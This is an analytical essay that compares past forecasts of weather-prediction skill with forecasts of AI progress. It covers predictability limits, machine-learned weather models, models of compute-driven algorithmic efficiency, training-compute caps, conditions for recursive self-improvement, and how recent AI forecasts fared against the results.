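The largest runs by Patel and Han used about 1,300 times less compute than the 2023 scale in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Patel and Han expect that data quality might matter less for larger models because they can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Repeating the four combinations of 2019 and 2025 recipes and datasets at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations would show whether the advantage of better data shrinks as compute grows.

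## Using past trends to forecast weather skill and AI capability

Extending a past trend can predict progress, even if its causes are unknown, as long as all the inputs keep growing as before. If growth in one input slows, the prediction depends on how much that input contributed. Three published expectations about weather forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Past predictions of weather skill

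In late 1998, Bengtsson estimated that forecasts were useful for seven to eight days and that this could be extended by another two or three. The estimate used Dalcher and Kalnay's equation of error growth and assumed perfect data assimilation, so Bengtsson treated it as an upper bound and called it "somewhat optimistic". A forecast counted as useful until its error variance reached three-quarters of the daily variance of the weather. By the earlier formula, 2V(1 − r), this limit corresponds to an anomaly correlation of 0.625, close to the usual threshold of 0.6.

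ECMWF's current user guide gives eight or nine days for a single forecast and about ten for the ensemble average. The gain since 1998 is about one day for single forecasts, or two to three days if we compare the ensemble average with the single forecasts of 1998. At the usual rate of a day per decade, the gain would have been 2.7 days. These ranges are rounded, but Bengtsson's estimate was reasonable for the next 25 years. It looks less reliable as an upper bound, since forecasts are still improving.

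Bengtsson also thought that progress was slowing, and took this as a sign that forecasts were nearing their limit. But ECMWF's forecasts improved fastest between 1995 and 2005, according to the 2019 exchange study. In the southern hemisphere, the error of its one-day forecasts fell by almost half in the four years to August 2001.

The apparent slowdown had two likely causes. First, Bengtsson's chart began with a simple Swedish model from 1979, whose one-day forecasts were no better than ECMWF's 4.5-day forecasts of 1998. Much of that gain came from replacing simple regional models with global ones, which can happen only once. Second, the chart showed errors in meters, which can make equal gains in forecast range look like shrinking improvements. If small errors double every 2.5 days, each extra day of range cuts the error at a given lead time by 24%, for example from 40 m to 30 m and then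 to 23 m.

Bengtsson was right that computers would keep getting about ten times faster every five or six years. He was less hopeful about observations, because balloon networks were shrinking and new satellites took years to plan. He underestimated how much more forecasting centers could still get out of satellite data with better assimilation.

ECMWF's own goals were much more ambitious. In *Evaluating Performance and Improvements of the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System*, Richardson and Haiden (2018) put average skill at about one week and reported that the center aimed, by 2025, to predict high-impact weather up to two weeks ahead and large-scale weather patterns up to four weeks ahead. They did not say what score would count as success, so nobody can strictly say whether the goals were met. An ensemble might give a useful early hint of a heat wave two weeks ahead even if its average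 skill runs out sooner. But average skill is still well short of two weeks. Gaining a week in seven years would have required ten times the usual rate of progress, so the two-week goal was more an aspiration than an extrapolation from past trends.

In 2022, Thompson and colleagues expected weather forecasts to improve more slowly as hardware progress slowed, but the improvement has not slowed so far. In 2025, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts made their largest improvement in over a decade when measured against ERA5, and machine-learned models were further ahead. This does not refute the prediction, because three years is a short time and the learned models moved much of the work to a different type of processor.

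The expected slowdown depends on how much of the past improvement computing power caused. If it caused the whole historical fall of 0.33 °F per tenfold increase, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the rate of improvement. In the earlier example, which fits the same historical record, computing power caused 0.1 °F of that fall, and other improvements lowered the error by 0.04 °F every year. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then slow the improvement by only 15%.

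### The limit of predictability

If errors always doubled at the same rate, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by one doubling time, so there would be no firm limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach. A limit appears if smaller errors grow faster. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* describes this as the butterfly effect, in which differences between forecasts grow faster as the initial differences shrink toward zero.

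Suppose errors in small weather features spread to features twice as large, and so on up to the largest weather systems. Suppose also that the last step takes five days and each earlier step takes 60% as long as the one after it. Counting back from the largest systems, the steps take 5, 3, 1.8, 1.1 days and so on, so their total cannot exceed 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. If observations were fine enough to cover the four longest steps, errors would take 10.9 days to reach the largest systems. Infinitely finer observations would add only 1.6 days.

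Meteorologists usually put the limit of forecast skill at about two weeks and credit Lorenz with the figure. Vonich and Hakim trace it instead to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model and extrapolated from that rate. Later estimates are longer. One study found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments that compared runs of a high-resolution model started from nearly identical conditions, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts, which removes much of the unpredictable detail, may extend skill to about 23 days.

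Vonich and Hakim's experiments with GraphCast suggested a much longer limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. For 61 dates in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions in hindsight so that the forecasts would better fit the weather of the following 32 days. The forecasts' anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Since the forecasts followed the real weather recorded in ERA5, they argued that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather.

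One objection is that GraphCast and similar models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, so they may be unsuitable for testing a limit that depends on it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four more recent models. Errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors.

A more serious objection is that the adjusted starting conditions may have made up for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

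Vonich and Hakim tested this directly in a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's parameters to fit each ten-day period. The table shows the average reduction in error over ten days for 36 dates in 2017.

| What they adjusted in hindsight | Reduction in GraphCast's error |
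|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| Model, with one correction for all ten days | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction each day | 87% |

Correcting the model worked almost as well as correcting the starting conditions, so a good fit does not show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% of the size of the model, cut the error at day ten by 71%. Because a correction can be fitted to a known outcome this easily, a close match is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the outcome.

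Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast's parameters. Changing the starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests much of the original correction was specific to GraphCast. The two models could still share errors, since both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their earlier result shows a longer predictability limit.

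The limit may also differ between parts of the atmosphere. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the 14-day limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, and that slowly changing large-scale patterns remain predictable for longer. This would explain some of the extra range. It also implies that adjusting the starting conditions separately for other learned models should give similar results. The test with Pangu-Weather did not check this because it reused conditions fitted to GraphCast.

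The exact limit matters little for predictions about the next decade. If single forecasts started from 8.5 days and gained one day per decade, they would take 65 years to reach a 15-day limit. Progress would probably slow well before then, but past scores do not yet show at what point.

### Two explanations for the same AI trend

Suppose that the compute used to train leading AI models grows fourfold a year, while better methods triple the efficiency with which developers use it. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year. There are at least two possible explanations for the growth in efficiency:

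- **Time-driven:** efficiency triples every year, whatever happens to compute.
- **Compute-driven:** efficiency equals compute to the power 0.79. Since 4^0.79 = 3, it also triples every year while compute quadruples.

The two explanations fit the past equally well, and their predictions differ only if compute grows faster or slower than fourfold a year.

| Growth of compute | Effective compute per year, time-driven | Effective compute per year, compute-driven |
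|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| None | 3-fold | No growth |

If a slowdown in chip supply cut the growth factor from four to two, effective compute would grow 216-fold in three years under the time-driven explanation and 42-fold under the other. More years of the old trend would not help distinguish the two explanations.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the compute-driven pattern. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and the ideas get harder to find. With A for efficiency and E for the compute used in experiments, they assume

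dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

A ratio of 0.79 gives the compute-driven case in the table. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue under this equation, but its growth rate would gradually fall toward zero.

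Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to METR's measure of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's projections of its spending imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

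To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with some leveling off at the top. This supports their estimate of the return to training compute, but it does not test whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, the assumption that separates the two explanations. They also note that other models could fit these results.

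The truth could also lie in between. Whitfill and colleagues show how the equation changes if both researchers and compute contribute. If growth in the number of researchers accounted for half of the growth in efficiency and continued during a compute freeze, efficiency would still grow about 1.7-fold (√3) a year.

### Limits on training compute

Efficiency could also depend on compute because some algorithmic improvements give larger gains at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which builds on small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if models had been trained with a constant 10¹⁸ operations. At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given performance would have halved every 13 months instead of every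 seven.

Even a halving time of 13 months may be too short. The experiments implied a gain of 1.58-fold a year at that scale between 2012 and 2023, which also comes to about 155-fold. If the 155-fold gain took place over those 11 years, the halving time is 18 months. Most of the gain at constant compute also came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

The difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs, such as a proposed treaty that would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency at the cap improved threefold a year, a permitted run in five years could achieve as much as a run 243 times as large would today. At 1.58-fold a year, the factor would be about 10. Forethought concludes that a compute cap would be more effective than people have assumed, and that there is less need to restrict research on algorithms as well.

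By the same reasoning, trying to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow would be less effective. A scale-dependent method becomes easier to discover as its advantage grows. Even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat the older LSTM networks, so it would be hard to keep people from noticing.

These conclusions rest mainly on evidence from pretraining. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought thinks it probably also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, but nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute. Among other methods, two studies found that mixture-of-experts designs become more useful with scale, while another found that filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

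### Automated research on fixed compute

The largest disagreement concerns what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of compute stayed fixed. Better algorithms would produce more capable AI, which would find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labor. The condition is

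return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The loop therefore accelerates if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

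Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI, and ln(4)/16 is about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

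The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, and researchers disagree about that rate. The next table shows the results of the same calculation using three estimates of the rate from the previous section, with all else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58-fold, experiments at constant compute | 0.42 | 37% |
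| 3-fold, loss on text | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold, Ho's judgment for all training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But if AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is too little in every row. The first row is also approximate, because the factor of 6.5 assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable, which isn't true when improvements depend on scale.

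The direct evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of AI research decisions, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But when METR had AI agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents quickly found cheap improvements, then made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each further 1% of speed. The agents may have run out of easy ideas or needed larger experiments.

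Past dependence on compute may also be a poor guide to how research would progress if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, developers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. Similarly, ECMWF made its model more efficient around 1990 because it lacked the computing power for a planned upgrade. Forethought adds that the methods available at today's scale may differ greatly from those at earlier scales, so freezing compute now could leave more to discover than freezing it in 2017 would have.

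In weather forecasting, the gains from the feedback loop between short forecasts and analyses level off. Suppose the error variance doubles between analyses, and each analysis adds a thermometer reading with an error variance of 1. If the first analysis has an error variance of 4, the next three have 0.89, 0.64 and 0.56, and the variance eventually settles at 0.5. Bengtsson derives a more general version of this result. Each improvement is smaller than the last, so a feedback loop does not always accelerate progress.

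### Weather and AI as subjects for forecasting

Weather skill is easier to predict than AI capability in several ways. Meteorologists have used the same 500 hPa scores for decades and get new results every day. A frozen forecast system helps them correct for periods when the weather was unusually predictable, and such a period explained much of the flat stretch after 2009. Progress is also slow, so a 20% error in estimating a rate of one day per decade adds up to only a fifth of a day after ten years.

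AI researchers have no equally stable measure. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Scores cannot go above 100% even if models keep improving, so researchers have to replace the test with a harder one. Time horizons have no such maximum, although measuring them requires ever longer tasks. Errors in a growth rate also compound. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of the expected sixfold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of eight after three years.

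AI capability has no known physical limit comparable to the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research could cause an acceleration.

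### The record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with predictions from several groups. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

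| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
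| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

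Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports better results for predictions made for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and it was 20 points too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench. How well forecasters appear to have done depends partly on which ones we count. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of a different panel, predicted 32% on FrontierMath for a year later than the group whose median was 40%.

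Forecasters could have gone wrong by expecting too little compute, data and research, or by expecting too little improvement from a given amount of these inputs. Todd's explanations point mostly to the second mistake. In March 2025, Todd correctly expected continued progress from pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better software around the models, but the numerical forecasts were still too low. Todd also misjudged what the inputs would produce by expecting too wide a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

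Another of Todd's mistakes was to think of progress in percentage points. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The next table extends FrontierMath's gain during 2025 by another year, both in percentage points and in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The result also depends on the starting score, which was 2%, or 24% if we include OpenAI's o3, announced shortly before the year began.

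| Score at the start of 2025 | Prediction for the end of 2026, percentage points | Prediction for the end of 2026, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The actual score reached 94% by September, close to the highest of these predictions. All four predictions were well above Todd's 32%, but forecasters in August 2025 did not yet know the end-of-year score.

Todd's remaining explanation could involve either kind of mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend could reflect more spending on reinforcement learning, better returns from it, or both. Todd scored only forecasts of results, so the scores can't show which of these happened.

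Forecasters could separate the two mistakes by also writing down the inputs they expect and how they turn those inputs into a prediction. Afterward, they could repeat the calculation with the actual inputs:

total miss = (result − recalculated prediction) + (recalculated prediction − original prediction)

The first bracket is the error about returns, and the second is the error about inputs. Whitfill and colleagues have published an online tool that converts any assumed path of compute into a path of time horizons, so their forecast can be scored this way once the actual compute is known.
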